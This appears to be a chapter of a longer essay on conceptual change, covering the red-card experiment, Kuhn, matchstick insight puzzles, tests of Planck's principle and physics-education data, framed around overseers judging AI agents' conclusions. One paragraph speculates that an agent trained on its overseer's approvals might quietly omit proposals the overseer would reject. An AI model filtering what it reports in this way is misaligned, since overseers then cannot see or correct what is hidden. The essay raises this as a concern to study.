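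Some students then suddenly recognized the card. "Good Lord, what have I been saying?" said one. But Bruner and Postman hesitated to call this sudden insight, because students had often felt for a while that something was wrong with the card before they could say what. Six complained that the symbols were upside down, which is how a red spade looks to someone who takes it for a heart. Two of those six still never recognized the card. Other students had no moment of surprise. The spade looked a little redder to them at each showing until they called it a red spade.

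Students recognized trick cards much faster once they had already seen one. Those who saw a trick card before anything else needed 360 milliseconds to recognize it, and those who had seen only ordinary cards needed 420, so practice with the device didn't help. After one trick card, students needed 230 milliseconds to recognize the next, and after two or three they needed 84. (No mixture of these figures can average 114, since every student had a first trick card, so Bruner and Postman presumably calculated that average differently from the figures here.) They acknowledged that their design could not fully separate the effect of a card's place in the series from the effect of what the student had seen before it.

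They explained the result by proposing that people resist perceiving what they do not expect, but this explanation is less secure than the result. *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists one repetition of the experiment, by John Horner and San Tung in 2011, and classes its outcome as mixed. Horner and Tung concluded that their findings did not fit the idea of resistance.

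### What Kuhn took from the cards

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn called the card experiment a "wonderfully simple and cogent schema" for scientific discovery. Scientists at first see only what they expect, then notice that something is wrong, and adjust their categories until they expect what had surprised them. Kuhn added in a footnote that even Postman, who knew all about the display in advance, found looking at the trick cards acutely uncomfortable. Philosophers were not used to arguments that drew on psychology in this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*.

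Kuhn's closest historical parallel, in the chapter *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, is the discovery of Uranus. Between 1690 and 1781, astronomers recorded it at least seventeen times as a star. One of the best of them saw it on four successive nights in 1769 and did not notice that it moved. In 1781 William Herschel, who had built a much better telescope, noticed that it had a disc, which is unusual for a star. He tracked its motion among the stars and announced that he had found a comet. Several months later, after attempts to fit a comet's orbit to it had failed, Anders Lexell suggested that it was a planet. Kuhn thought this change prepared astronomers to see other planets, though he called the evidence equivocal. Using standard instruments, they found twenty small ones in the first half of the nineteenth century.

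The philosopher N. R. Hanson had already used gestalt pictures in much the same way in *Patterns of Discovery*, published four years before Kuhn's book. He imagined Tycho Brahe, who believed that the sun goes round the earth, and Johannes Kepler, who believed the reverse, watching the dawn together. The same light reaches both men's eyes, but Tycho sees the sun rise, while Kepler sees the horizon drop away from a stationary sun. Hanson thought that what a person knows is already part of how they see, so the two men do not first have the same experience and then interpret it differently. Kuhn agreed, and rejected the usual view that Priestley and Lavoisier both saw oxygen and drew different conclusions from it.

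Kuhn also acknowledged limits to the comparison. Someone looking at the duck-rabbit can switch back and forth, and so knows that the drawing has stayed the same. In the card experiment, the experimenter knows which card was in the device and can persuade the student that it stayed the same. Scientists can't switch back at will, and no one outside the research can tell them what they were really looking at. Kuhn points out that a convert to Copernicus says he once took the moon for a planet and was mistaken, not that it used to look like a planet and now looks like a satellite. So historians cannot expect scientists to report these shifts, and have to infer them from what scientists did. Kuhn conceded that the psychological experiments could be suggestive but could not demonstrate anything about careful scientific observation. He also described the changes that scientists go through in training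 as "usually more gradual and almost always irreversible", whereas the switch between duck and rabbit is sudden and reversible. Holzhey remarks that one might wonder why Kuhn used the metaphor at all. He seems to have valued it as an elementary model that his readers had tried for themselves.

The metaphor also suits one person better than a profession. A drawing flips for one viewer at one moment, but Kuhn wrote that a new interpretation of nature comes first to one person or a few, who then have to win over everyone else. Kirwan gave up phlogiston and Priestley never did, so chemistry as a whole did not switch at a single moment.

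Another objection, made in *What Is Kuhn's Problem?*, is that Kuhn treats scientists' deliberation as a consequence of how they see things, when deliberation can itself make a new way of seeing possible. The discovery of Uranus seems to support this objection. Herschel saw a disc through his telescope, measured its motion and wrongly concluded that it was a comet. Lexell concluded that it was a planet after calculations had ruled out a comet. Astronomers had known of planets since antiquity but had no reason to expect a new one, and a few months of observation and arithmetic changed their minds without requiring any new concepts.

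### Moving one match

Psychologists can study sudden shifts more closely in puzzles, because they know the solution and can time how long people take to find it. In *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999) wanted to explain why people get stuck on problems they are able to solve. A person tries everything that past experience suggests, gets stuck, and then sometimes sees the answer without receiving any new information.

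Stellan Ohlsson's answer was that past experience shapes how we represent a problem, and that this representation sometimes leaves out the solution. Searching harder then doesn't help, and the solver has to change the representation, a process psychologists call representational change. Ohlsson proposed two ways this happens. In one, the solver drops a constraint, an assumption about what counts as a solution. Someone who has to get through a locked door in an emergency should perhaps stop looking for the key and look for an axe. In the other, the solver breaks up a chunk, a group of parts that experience has taught them to see as one thing. Ohlsson and his colleagues thought both were unintentional responses to repeated failure.

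To test the theory, they used false equations in Roman numerals, made of matchsticks. The solver has to make each equation true by moving exactly one match. Take III = III + III, or 3 = 6. Moving a match from one numeral to another, the obvious idea, can't work because the numerals contain nine matches, which can't be split equally between the two sides. Taking the upright match out of the plus sign leaves a minus sign and a spare match, but the two sides still differ whichever numeral you add it to. The solution is to lay the upright match flat next to the other one, which turns the plus sign into an equals sign and gives III = III = III.

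Anyone who can count can see that this is true. Knoblich and colleagues think people miss it because school arithmetic has taught them that an equation describes a calculation, with an operation on one side and a result on the other. Solvers therefore do not think of changing a plus sign into an equals sign, let alone of writing a statement that calculates nothing. The theory predicts that an assumption about the form of the whole equation will be harder to drop than one about a single number, because more has to change with it.

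The equation XI = III + III is difficult for a different reason. You can solve it by sliding one match of the X to make a V, which gives VI = III + III. This only changes a number, as in the easiest puzzles, but the solver has to see the X as two separate matches. People readily see VII as a V and two I's because each of those parts is also a numeral. Neither match in an X is a numeral by itself, so people tend to see the X as a single sign.

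Twenty students in Hamburg attempted six puzzles, then six more of the same types with mostly different numerals. They had five minutes for each puzzle, and Knoblich and colleagues counted an unsolved one as 300 seconds. The table gives an example and the median times for each type.

| Example | Solution | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | 40 seconds | 33 seconds |
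| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | 140 seconds | 42 seconds |
| I = II + II | I = III − II | 155 seconds | 38 seconds |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | 300 seconds | 10 seconds |

So at least half the students failed to find the double equals sign in five minutes, and half of them solved the next such puzzle within about ten seconds. Similarly, in a larger experiment, 78 students in Chicago solved 66% of the puzzles in the first set and 96% in the second. Whether the second set reused the numerals from the first, or their order, made almost no difference to how many puzzles the students solved, so they must have learned something more general than the answer to one puzzle.

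Other theories of insight have trouble explaining the differences between puzzles. One theory is that solvers get into a rut by repeating the same wrong moves, and need a break or a change of scene to get out. But these solvers had no break and looked at an unchanging screen, and many still found the solution. The theory also doesn't explain why people should get more stuck on the double equals sign than on changing II to III. The gestalt psychologists' idea that the whole picture reorganizes itself may well be right, but it doesn't predict which puzzles will take longest. In *Resolving Impasses in Problem Solving*, the researchers who had proposed the two mechanisms in earlier work also recorded people's eye movements as they solved matchstick puzzles. The results were consistent with their theory, though an independent test would carry more weight.

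### Whether a hint is enough

When students ran out of time, Knoblich and colleagues told them the solution. One sentence, such as "turn the plus sign into an equals sign", was apparently enough, since the puzzle types no longer differed significantly in difficulty in the second set. However, these figures combine students who were told the answer with those who found it.

A third experiment came closer to testing a hint. Of 34 students in Hamburg and Munich, 18 began with ordinary puzzles like the ones above. The other 16 began with puzzles that already had two equals signs, such as VI = III = III, which is solved by turning the second equals sign into a plus sign. All 16 solved that puzzle. When they later got an ordinary puzzle whose solution has two equals signs, 94% solved it, with a median time of 11 seconds. Of the students who began with ordinary puzzles, 61% solved it, with a median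 time of 175 seconds.

Seeing that an equation may have two equals signs therefore seems to remove most of the difficulty. But these students had also practised the required move in reverse, so they had received more than a hint. A better test would just tell people that two equals signs are allowed. A hint also has to address the right obstacle. Starting from an equation with two equals signs made no significant difference to puzzles that required breaking up an X. 69% of students solved those, compared with 61% of students who met them in the ordinary form.

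A hint like this only adds a step. The students had the concepts of "plus", "equals" and "three", and Bruner and Postman's students had the concepts of "red" and "spade", but an assumption about how these could go together stopped them. Scherr and colleagues' students, by contrast, had to change what they meant by "simultaneous", and many had not managed it even after the tutorials. A sudden shift is therefore poor evidence that the listener needed new concepts. If anything, a shift that follows a single sentence suggests that they already had the concepts and were combining them wrongly.

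That is good news for an overseer who is stuck on an agent's conclusion, because the right sentence might be enough, but that sentence is hard to find. People don't usually know which assumption is holding them back, so they can't ask for the hint they need. An explainer who has never made that assumption may not think to mention it. The psychologists' puzzles are also much smaller than a scientific theory. Knoblich and colleagues note that Robert Weisberg and others, who studied the work of artists and scientists, describe a gradual transformation of past experience, with repeated revisions. Knoblich's team rejects that account for puzzles that people solve in minutes, but accepts that it fits creative work that takes much longer.

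### Confident and wrong

People who suddenly see an answer usually feel sure of it, but the students in the card experiment often felt sure of wrong answers. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. In six cases, a student repeated a wrong answer more than fifty times, up to exposures of a full second, and never corrected it. Bruner and Postman thought that people settle on a wrong reading too early because part of it is confirmed. The card did have three black symbols, and the outline of a heart is similar to that of a spade. The students had either missed or explained away the one detail that did not fit.

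Most of these were mistakes of recognition and may not have come with any feeling of discovery. Kuhn gives better examples of a new way of seeing that was wrong. Herschel stopped seeing a star and saw a comet, which was an improvement but still a mistake. Galileo saw a weight swinging on a string as a pendulum, a body that almost repeats the same motion again and again, while followers of Aristotle had seen it as a stone falling with difficulty. Much of his best physics came from this view, but he also reported that a pendulum takes the same time for every swing, however wide, up to 90 degrees on either side. A swing that wide takes about 18% longer than a small one. Kuhn comments that Galileo's view led him to see more regularity than there is.

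We can't determine from either experiment how often sudden insights are correct. Knoblich and colleagues' students pressed a button when they believed they had the solution, and kept working if it was wrong. The researchers measured how many puzzles the students solved and how long they took, but did not count the wrong solutions. To find the rate, they would have had to ask after each answer whether it had come suddenly or step by step, and compare how often each kind was correct. To produce false insights deliberately, they could have given the students a misleading cue before the puzzle and checked whether the wrong answer felt just as certain.

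If sudden answers turned out to be right more often than others, that would be some reason to trust a hunch about a matchstick puzzle, but it would not help an overseer much. The evidence would come from people solving small, single-solution puzzles by themselves. An overseer's feeling of sudden understanding would come from an agent's explanation, and a good explanation of a false conclusion could produce the same feeling. Or the overseer, like Scherr and colleagues' students, might have understood something simpler than what the agent meant.

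None of this matters with the puzzles, because anyone can count the matches to confirm that VI = III + III. An overseer needs an equivalent check that does not depend on the feeling, such as testing a prediction that follows from the conclusion. Herschel's comet failed that kind of check within months, when astronomers found that it did not follow a comet's orbit.

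## Darwin, plate tectonics and eminent deaths as tests of Planck's principle

Priestley still believed in phlogiston when he died in 1804. Max Planck, the physicist who began quantum theory, thought this was typical of a new theory's opponents. In his *Scientific Autobiography*, he wrote that a new scientific truth rarely wins them over. Planck's principle is his claim that it succeeds because they "eventually die" and younger people have known the new idea from the start.

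If adults could hardly ever acquire new concepts, conclusions that require them would spread much as Planck described. Students would learn the concepts from the start, their teachers would never fully adopt them, and longer explanations would not help. Kuhn and Feyerabend both cited Planck's remark when they argued that evidence alone does not decide scientific revolutions. If Planck was right, an organization whose overseer cannot follow an agent's conclusion might do better to replace the overseer than to explain the conclusion again.

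Planck implies that older scientists convert later than younger ones, that committed opponents never convert, and that a theory cannot spread until those opponents die. Any one of these claims could be true without the others. Older scientists might take a few years longer and still all convert. A few opponents might hold out for life while everyone else ignores them, so that their deaths change nothing. And a death might open up a field even though the dead scientist had fully understood the new ideas.

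Some opponents never convert. Peter Messeri's *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (1988) names three: Priestley, who rejected the oxygen theory; Louis Agassiz, who rejected evolution; and Harold Jeffreys, who rejected moving continents. But all three theories were widely accepted before these men died. Most chemists had accepted oxygen before Priestley died, and most British scientists had accepted evolution before Agassiz died in 1873. Jeffreys died in 1989, about two decades after most geologists had accepted moving continents.

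Planck's own experience doesn't fit his principle very well either. He was thinking of the cool reception of his early work on the second law of thermodynamics, including his claim that the flow of heat from a hot body to a cold one cannot be reversed. Messeri inferred from Planck's rather vague dates that physicists accepted this claim little more than ten years after he first tried to interest them in it. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leader of the opposition, was only five years older than Planck, while Ludwig Boltzmann, who helped persuade physicists, was fourteen years older.

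Planck later opposed a new theory himself. Einstein argued that light comes in separate packets of energy, and claimed that this followed from the law of heat radiation that Planck had discovered. Planck refused to give up the wave theory of light for what he called a few highly controversial arguments. He knew the radiation law better than anyone, so he almost certainly understood Einstein's claim, but he thought the wave theory had too much evidence behind it.

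### Darwin's colleagues

The best-known test of the principle is *Planck's Principle* (1978), in which David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond asked whether younger British scientists accepted evolution sooner than older ones. They followed scientists' opinions from 1859, when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, to 1869. The sample was 78 people according to the medical humanities journal Hektoen International, but other accounts give different numbers.

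The great majority had accepted evolution by 1869, and among them, age in 1859 was unrelated to how quickly they did so. The small minority who still held out after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than those who had converted. Later writers have therefore cited the study for opposite conclusions. Some present this gap as confirmation of Planck, while Hektoen International reports that age had no influence.

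The result for the majority seems to me more informative, because it covers far more people and ten years is too short for one generation to replace another.

 Most of these people had learned their science before 1859, and they changed their minds anyway.

The historian Edward Larson points out that Darwin kept descent with modification, the idea that living species descend from earlier, different ones, separate from natural selection, his explanation of how they change. In 1863 Darwin wrote that he cared a good deal about natural selection, but that it was "utterly unimportant compared to the question of Creation or Modification". During the 1860s and 1870s scientists increasingly doubted that natural selection was enough to explain evolution. Darwin responded in later editions by giving more room to an older idea, that animals pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives.

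Descent with modification requires fairly little in the way of new concepts. Everyone knows what ancestors and cousins are, and Darwin extended the idea from families to species. A naturalist who defined a species as a fixed kind might have heard "species change" as a contradiction, much as a Newtonian does with the two sparks on Beth's train. But if many British naturalists thought this way, most of them stopped within ten years. Natural selection is probably harder to understand, because it explains change in a species by differences in how well its members survive and breed, not by something that happens to a typical member. So a study of who accepted natural selection, and when, would be a better test of whether needing new concepts holds people back. Even then, a scientist who doubted that natural selection was sufficient might have understood it very well.

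### Chemists and economic historians

The evidence on the oxygen theory comes from the sociologist H. Gilman McCann, who examined scientific papers written between 1760 and 1795. Overall, older authors were less likely to use Lavoisier's theory in their papers. But according to Messeri's summary of the data, the first converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier. Younger authors did not lead in adopting the theory until after 1785, when most of the conversions took place.

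McCann also reported that the average age of French scientists fell in this period while that of British scientists rose, and he argued that this slowed the acceptance of oxygen in Britain among scientists of every age. If so, young British chemists lagged too, and their own age can't explain that. They may have learned phlogiston from older teachers or been reluctant to contradict the people who would decide on their careers. We can't determine which from two national averages, and Britain and France differed in many other ways in those years.

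How long chemists took to accept Lavoisier's theory depends on when we start counting. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier calls Priestley very much an exception, and says chemists accepted the theory within a matter of years once Lavoisier had put it into a form that explained the main facts. Before that, he says, they were resisting ideas that were half-baked even in Lavoisier's own mind. This seems fair, though Chang's list of resisters suggests that quite a few others held out alongside Priestley.

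Arthur Diamond, Hull's co-author, went on to study the acceptance of cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study history. *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (1980) reports that year of birth had a statistically significant effect but explained less than 10% of the variance in acceptance among scholars. Knowing when scholars were born would therefore reduce the typical error in guessing how far each accepted cliometrics by about 5% at most, since the square root of 0.9 is about 0.95. One would expect age to matter more, because the method requires mathematics that few historians learn as students.

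### Geologists and moving continents

Plate tectonics at first seems to fit Planck's principle better, because geologists resisted the idea of moving continents for some forty years. Since the middle of the nineteenth century, they had assumed that the earth's crust does not move sideways. Alfred Wegener proposed that continents drift, and other scientists attacked him fiercely in the 1920s. By the early 1970s, the great majority of earth scientists had accepted that the crust consists of large plates that move slowly over the layer below.

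But Wegener's theory differed from plate tectonics. The physicist James Trefil notes that it contained mistakes, such as the claim that the average height of the continents increases over time, and that it lacked a mechanism that could move a continent. Plate tectonics supplied one, the slow circulation of hot rock in the earth's mantle. Wegener's critics could state his conclusion and say what was wrong with it, so they must have had the concepts to understand it. Some of their objections were good, given the evidence they had.

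New evidence emerged in the 1960s. Molten rock that rises along a ridge in the ocean floor is magnetized as it cools, in the direction of the earth's magnetic field, which reverses from time to time. If the sea floor spreads outward from the ridge, it should have matching magnetic stripes on both sides, and oceanographers found them. Further evidence came from earthquakes and sediments. Trefil says that scientists then gave up the idea of a fixed earth in less than five years.

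Messeri studied this change through the publications of 96 North American earth scientists working on relevant problems in the 1960s and early 1970s. He determined the year each began doing research that assumed a moving crust. He also allowed for their specialities and professional standing, since both tend to vary with age.

Before 1966, the few scientists who had adopted the new view were much older than the rest. Messeri measured age by career length. Those who had adopted the view by 1963 had careers on average 19 years longer than those who had not, and those who adopted it in 1964 had careers 23 years longer. From 1966, as the evidence came in, the gap narrowed and then reversed, and younger scientists became more likely to convert.

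Messeri had expected this from McCann's data on the French chemists. He reasoned that supporting an unpopular theory can damage a career, and that established scientists can take that risk more safely than beginners. Once a theory is respectable, the risk goes away, and younger scientists, who have less published work to defend, move faster. On this account, a scientist's age affects what they dare to support in print but is little evidence of what they can understand.

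The early converts had spent the longest time assuming a fixed crust, which is evidence against the idea that long experience with one set of concepts makes another unreachable. Experience may even have helped them, by making them aware of more facts that the old theory couldn't explain. But there were only a few early converts, and they may have been unusual.

Scientists who took longer to accept plate tectonics may have understood it well. Xavier Le Pichon, who helped to develop the theory, writes in *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2019) that scientists adopted it in large numbers before anyone had demonstrated it, and while a few major observations still seemed to contradict it. They set these observations aside to be explained later because the theory accounted so well for their other measurements. A geologist who gave the apparent contradictions a little more weight could have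 held out for several years with the same concepts and facts as everyone else.

### What a scientist's age stands for

Even if a study of one theory found that older scientists converted later, it would be hard to tell why. Someone who was 60 in 1859 had learned natural history around 1820 and had about forty years of work to defend. Their slowness could come from ageing, from the concepts they learned as students or from what they stood to lose. The sociologist Bernard Barber suggested in 1961 that the important factors were of the last sort, such as a long list of publications based on the old theory, or membership of a particular school.

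People who change fields could help separate these explanations. A physicist who takes up geology at fifty has not spent decades assuming a fixed crust, unlike geologists of the same age. If old concepts hold people back, such newcomers should accept plate tectonics about as quickly as students do, but if ageing is the cause, they should be as slow as geologists their own age.

Another difficulty with Planck's claim that opponents never convert is that older people have less time left to change their minds. Suppose every opponent, whatever their age, has a one in ten chance of converting each year. About 93% of those with 25 years left to live will convert, but only about 41% of those with five years left. The people who die unconverted will therefore be mostly old, even though age has no effect on how easily anyone is persuaded. So a list of elderly holdouts is weak evidence that older people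 are harder to persuade.

All of these studies also chose theories that were later accepted. In the same period, some geologists proposed that the earth was expanding, which would also explain why the coastlines of separate continents fit together. Geologists who accepted that idea quickly were open to new ideas but wrong. To find out whether older scientists are worse at recognizing good theories, we would have to include the bad theories they rejected.

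*Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* partly avoids this problem because it does not begin with a famous theory. It uses the text of nearly all biomedical articles published since 1946 to identify new ideas and the articles that build on them. Younger researchers' papers were more likely to build on new ideas, and papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author were the most likely to. In biomedicine, the first author has usually done the work and the last author runs the laboratory.

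Somewhat like an overseer, a laboratory head has to approve work that may rest on ideas newer than their own training. The pairing result suggests that an experienced supervisor does not have to slow such work down. But a supervisor could sign a paper without fully understanding its new idea, and we can't tell from counts of published papers how often that happens.

### What happened after 452 deaths

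None of this tests Planck's claim that deaths are what allow new ideas to spread. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested it by comparing fields that lost a leading scientist with similar fields that did not. They chose biomedical research, where they thought one set of basic ideas had held since around 1970, so they studied ordinary scientific progress rather than a conceptual revolution.

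They began with 12,935 eminent life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the profession, who had received unusually large grants, had many citations or patents, had been elected to a national academy, or had shown great promise early on. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants. The deaths were premature only in that sense, since the median age was 61 and the oldest was 91. About 41% died suddenly and 51% after a long illness.

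The researchers defined each dead scientist's field using the "related articles" function of PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. The function compares the words in titles and abstracts, and the subject keywords that professional indexers assign. It ignores who wrote a paper and whom they cited. Asking experts or following citations might have drawn the field's boundaries around the scientist's friends.

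Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003, was the last author of twelve papers in his final five years. One of them, on how yeast forms spores, had 72 related articles. The researchers treated that set as one small subfield, and did the same for his other papers. The 452 scientists had 3,076 subfields in total. Half of the pairs of subfields belonging to the same scientist had no article in common.

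For comparison, they looked for papers from the same journal and year whose last author was an eminent scientist who was still alive. The two scientists had to be within five years of each other in age, and the papers had to have similar numbers of authors and citations. Herskowitz's yeast paper got ten matches, including one on hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. In all, the matching produced 31,142 control subfields. They assigned each one the death date of the scientist it was matched with, as if its own leader had died then.

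They could then compare the change in output after a death with the change over the same period in the control subfields. This isolates the effect of the death if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same course, as they had before the deaths. The model also adjusted for the calendar year, the subfield's age and its usual level of activity. After a death, it multiplies a subfield's expected output by *e* to the power β. Output by people who had never written a paper with the dead scientist rose by 8.6% (β = 0.082), while output by former co-authors fell by 20.7% (β = −0.232). Azoulay and colleagues did not count the star's own papers, so the loss of those papers does not explain the decrease.

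Collaborators' output fell by a fifth and everyone else's rose by a twelfth, but collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%. That estimate is too imprecise to distinguish clearly from no change. Outsiders published roughly 3.3 papers a year in an average subfield, so their increase amounts to only about one extra paper every two and a half to three and a half years, depending on the statistical method.

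The increase was much larger for some kinds of paper than for others. The table gives the changes for papers by people who had never collaborated with the star.

| Papers by non-collaborators | Change after the death |
|---|---|
| All | +8.6% |
| Least cited quarter of biomedical papers | −2.8% (may be chance) |
| Between the top 5% and the top 1% by citations | +26% |
| Most cited 1% | +38% |
| Cite earlier work in the subfield | −2.3% (may be chance) |
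| Cite no earlier work in the subfield | +14% |

The newcomers tended to write on the subfield's central topics, but they relied on recent work from elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that their results lend credence to Planck's remark about a new generation, but the newcomers were not especially young. Most had published little or nothing in the subfield before, though many had careers in other fields. Their papers also did not generally overturn what the subfield believed. On a measure of how far later research abandons the sources that a paper drew on, the papers were not radically disruptive.

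### Why outsiders had stayed away

An eminent scientist could keep newcomers out by turning down their grant applications or rejecting their papers. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that this happened directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that assess applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, and another three edited journals.

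They think it more likely that outsiders did not want to compete with a famous scientist. Outsiders' output rose by 13% after the death of a star with more citations than the median, and by 4% after the death of a less-cited star. When they ranked the stars by funding instead, the increases were 18% and 1%.

Collaborators could apparently keep outsiders out of a field after its leader died. The increase was smaller where more of these collaborators sat on grant panels, and where scientists in the subfield worked mainly with one another. Several of these differences could be due to chance, and Azoulay and colleagues warn that comparisons between kinds of subfield show correlations, not causes.

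These findings can be explained without assuming that anyone failed to understand an idea. The outsiders already knew the ideas they brought in. The scientists who died may have understood those ideas too, but no one asked them. Losing a colleague who brought in money, students and ideas is enough to explain why the collaborators' output fell.

The same sort of deterrence might arise between an overseer and an AI agent. If developers train an agent on its overseer's approvals, it may learn to leave out proposals that the overseer would probably reject. The overseer would then see a long run of conclusions that made sense, with no reason to notice what was missing. This is speculation, based only on an analogy with a study of biologists.

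The ages of the dead scientists are another reason to doubt that fixed ideas explain the result. If fields stagnate because old people cannot take up new concepts, they should gain most when the oldest leaders die, but Azoulay and colleagues found that most of the effect came from the subfields of scientists who died younger. For the older ones it was small and uncertain, perhaps because they had already lost some of their influence. Either way, the increase seems to depend on how much a leader still dominated a field, and the subfields that gained most were those whose leader's work had been losing momentum.

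The newcomers' total output did not rise, because they wrote fewer papers in the fields they came from. Azoulay and colleagues concluded in their 2015 working paper that stars tend to hold on to their positions "a bit too long". But they drew no policy conclusions in the published article, reasoning that a leader who controls a new field can help it develop shared assumptions and methods, and that the prospect of such control may encourage scientists to take risks early on.

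## Physics students and how long a new concept of force takes

Scientists have careers to protect, so when one of them is slow to accept a theory, we can rarely tell whether the new concepts were the obstacle. Students in a first physics course have no stake in whether Newton was right. Their teachers can also give them the same test before and after the course, and have done so with tens of thousands of students, mostly to find out whether they learned Newton's concept of force.

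### A ball thrown straight up

The best-known test is the Force Concept Inventory, which David Hestenes and two colleagues published in 1992. According to PhysPort's *Force Concept Inventory (FCI)*, it is a half-hour multiple-choice test in everyday language, with wrong answers that appeal to common sense. In question 13, a boy throws a ball straight up, and students choose which forces act on it after it leaves his hand, ignoring the air. The correct answer is gravity alone, pulling down with the same strength on the way up and down. The hand stops pushing when the ball leaves it. The ball keeps rising only because it is already moving, and gravity slows it and brings it back.

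The most common wrong answer adds an upward force that fades as the ball rises, leaving only gravity on the way down. This treats force as something the hand puts into the ball and the ball then uses up. In Newton's physics, a force is a push or pull that one object exerts on another, and it changes motion instead of keeping it going. As with "simultaneous", the everyday meaning of "force" makes the physics concept harder to learn.

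*Exploring Pedagogical Content Knowledge of Physics Instructors and Teaching Assistants* (Maries and Singh, 2013) gives the answers of University of Pittsburgh students before and after ordinary lecture courses, some using only algebra and others using calculus.

| Answer to question 13 | Algebra course: before | After | Calculus course: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity alone | 12% | 35% | 33% | 61% |
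| Gravity, plus an upward force that fades | 64% | 50% | 51% | 31% |

Half the students in the algebra course still chose the fading force at the end. The students tested before and after the course were not all the same, so differences between classes may explain part of the change. But a lecture course at the University of Oregon also had little effect. Researchers there gave the same 240 students a similar test before and after the course, and the change averaged about 7%.

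Three other questions at Pittsburgh are even more informative, because students could go wrong on them in two ways. A student asked for the forces on a puck sliding over a frictionless surface might leave out the upward push of the surface, since many beginners don't know that a surface pushes at all. The student might also include a nonexistent force in the direction of motion. The table shows how often students in the algebra course made each mistake.

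| Situation | Left out the push or pull of the surface or rope: before | After | Added a force in the direction of motion: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puck sliding on a frictionless surface | 41% | 17% | 76% | 56% |
| Ball moving round a frictionless channel | 36% | 15% | 86% | 73% |
| Boy swinging on a rope | 62% | 30% | 86% | 71% |

The course removed about half or more of the first mistake but only a sixth to a quarter of the second. That is roughly what one would expect if a missing concept is easier to teach than one that conflicts with what the student already thinks. Many students added the new force to their list and kept the old one. The share who named gravity, the push of the channel and a force of motion, which is a more complete answer but still wrong, rose from 25% to 44%.

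Students can memorize a law of physics without acquiring the new concept of force it depends on. Hestenes reported in 1998 that nearly 80% of students could state Newton's third law (when one object pushes another, the second pushes back equally hard) at the beginning of an introductory college course, but fewer than 15% fully understood it at the end.

### How much a course can change

Teachers who want to compare courses face a difficulty, since a class that starts with a high score has less room to improve. Richard Hake's solution was the normalized gain, written *g*, which is the share of the possible improvement that a class achieves:

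*g* = (average after − average before) / (100 − average before)

*Comparing large lecture mechanics curricula using the Force Concept Inventory* (2011) reports that students taught with a traditional curriculum averaged 48.9% on the inventory before the course and 71.3% after it. They gained 22.4 of a possible 51.1 points, so their normalized gain, *g*, was about 0.44.

*Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (Hake, 1998) covers 62 high school, college and university courses with 6,542 students, using results from the Force Concept Inventory and an earlier test like it. The average gain was 0.23 in the 14 courses that relied mainly on lectures. It was 0.48 in the 48 courses where students spent much of their time solving problems together and getting immediate feedback. Gains had almost no correlation with a class's starting score (0.02), so the higher gains in the interactive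 courses were not just due to better-prepared students.

Hake acknowledged that his survey favoured outstanding courses, because he had asked for results in talks and e-mails and teachers rarely publish low gains. He thought lecturers had also kept quiet about poor results, which would make the lecture average too high. The teachers who used interactive methods may have been more enthusiastic or spent more time on the topics in the test. A newer curriculum doesn't guarantee higher scores. In the 2011 comparison, students on the newer Matter & Interactions curriculum started level with those on the traditional one but scored lower at the end.

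*Secondary analysis of teaching methods in introductory physics* (Von Korff, Archibeque and colleagues, 2016) covered 72 papers on about 600 classes and 45,000 students in the United States and Canada. Interactive classes again gained more than lecture classes, whatever the class size, type of institution or students' admission test scores. Gains varied a good deal within both groups, and one class did worse after the course than before. Selective publication could affect this survey too.

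*Relative benefits of different active learning methods to conceptual physics learning* (Sundstrom, Gambrell and colleagues, 2025) compares interactive methods in courses at 28 American institutions. Improvement over a semester is given as an effect size, the change in the average score divided by the spread of the scores. Courses that used Peer Instruction, where students answer a question in a lecture, discuss it with their neighbours and answer again, improved least, by 0.58. Courses that used worksheets designed to bring out misconceptions and resolve them, like the ones Scherr and colleagues wrote, improved by 0.90. Courses that replaced most lecturing with group problems and laboratory work improved most, by 1.24. The study had no lecture group for comparison, and instructors had chosen their own methods, so we can't tell how much of the difference the methods caused.

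These figures give a rough idea of how long the change takes. An average interactive course closes about half the gap to a perfect score in one term. If two more terms each closed 48% of the remaining gap, a class that began at 49% would reach 73% after one term, 86% after two and 93% after three. That is probably optimistic, because the students who are still wrong after one term are likely to be the hardest to teach, and most courses move on to other topics.

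Poor explanation does not seem to be the main problem. Hake cites a 1985 study by Ibrahim Halloun and Hestenes in which the students of four professors with very different lecturing styles all gained about the same small amount. If unclear lectures had been holding students back, the students of the better lecturers should have gained more. But the study covered only four professors, and interactive courses may owe part of their advantage to the extra practice and correction they give students.

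### What stands in the way

In 1982 George Posner and three colleagues applied Kuhn's ideas about scientific revolutions to how individual students learn. They proposed that people give up a central concept only if they are dissatisfied with it and find the new one intelligible, plausible and fruitful (able to help with problems the old one can't solve). A clear lecture on force makes Newton's concept intelligible, but a student whose idea of a fading force explains every throw they have ever seen has no reason to be dissatisfied. Beth's tape player was an attempt to create that dissatisfaction, though it did not always work.

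The psychologist Michelene Chi thinks concepts like force are hard to learn because students put them in the wrong basic category. They treat heat, electric current and force as kinds of stuff that an object can contain, lose or use up, whereas physicists think of them as processes or interactions. Students then interpret new facts about force as facts about this stuff. According to Chi, a teacher should first teach the right category, which the student may not have, and then move the concept into it. In an experiment James Slotta and Chi published in 2006, students learned more from a text on electricity if they first had a general lesson on the relevant kind of process. If this holds widely, an overseer could prepare for an agent's conclusion by first studying simpler examples of the kind of thing it is about.

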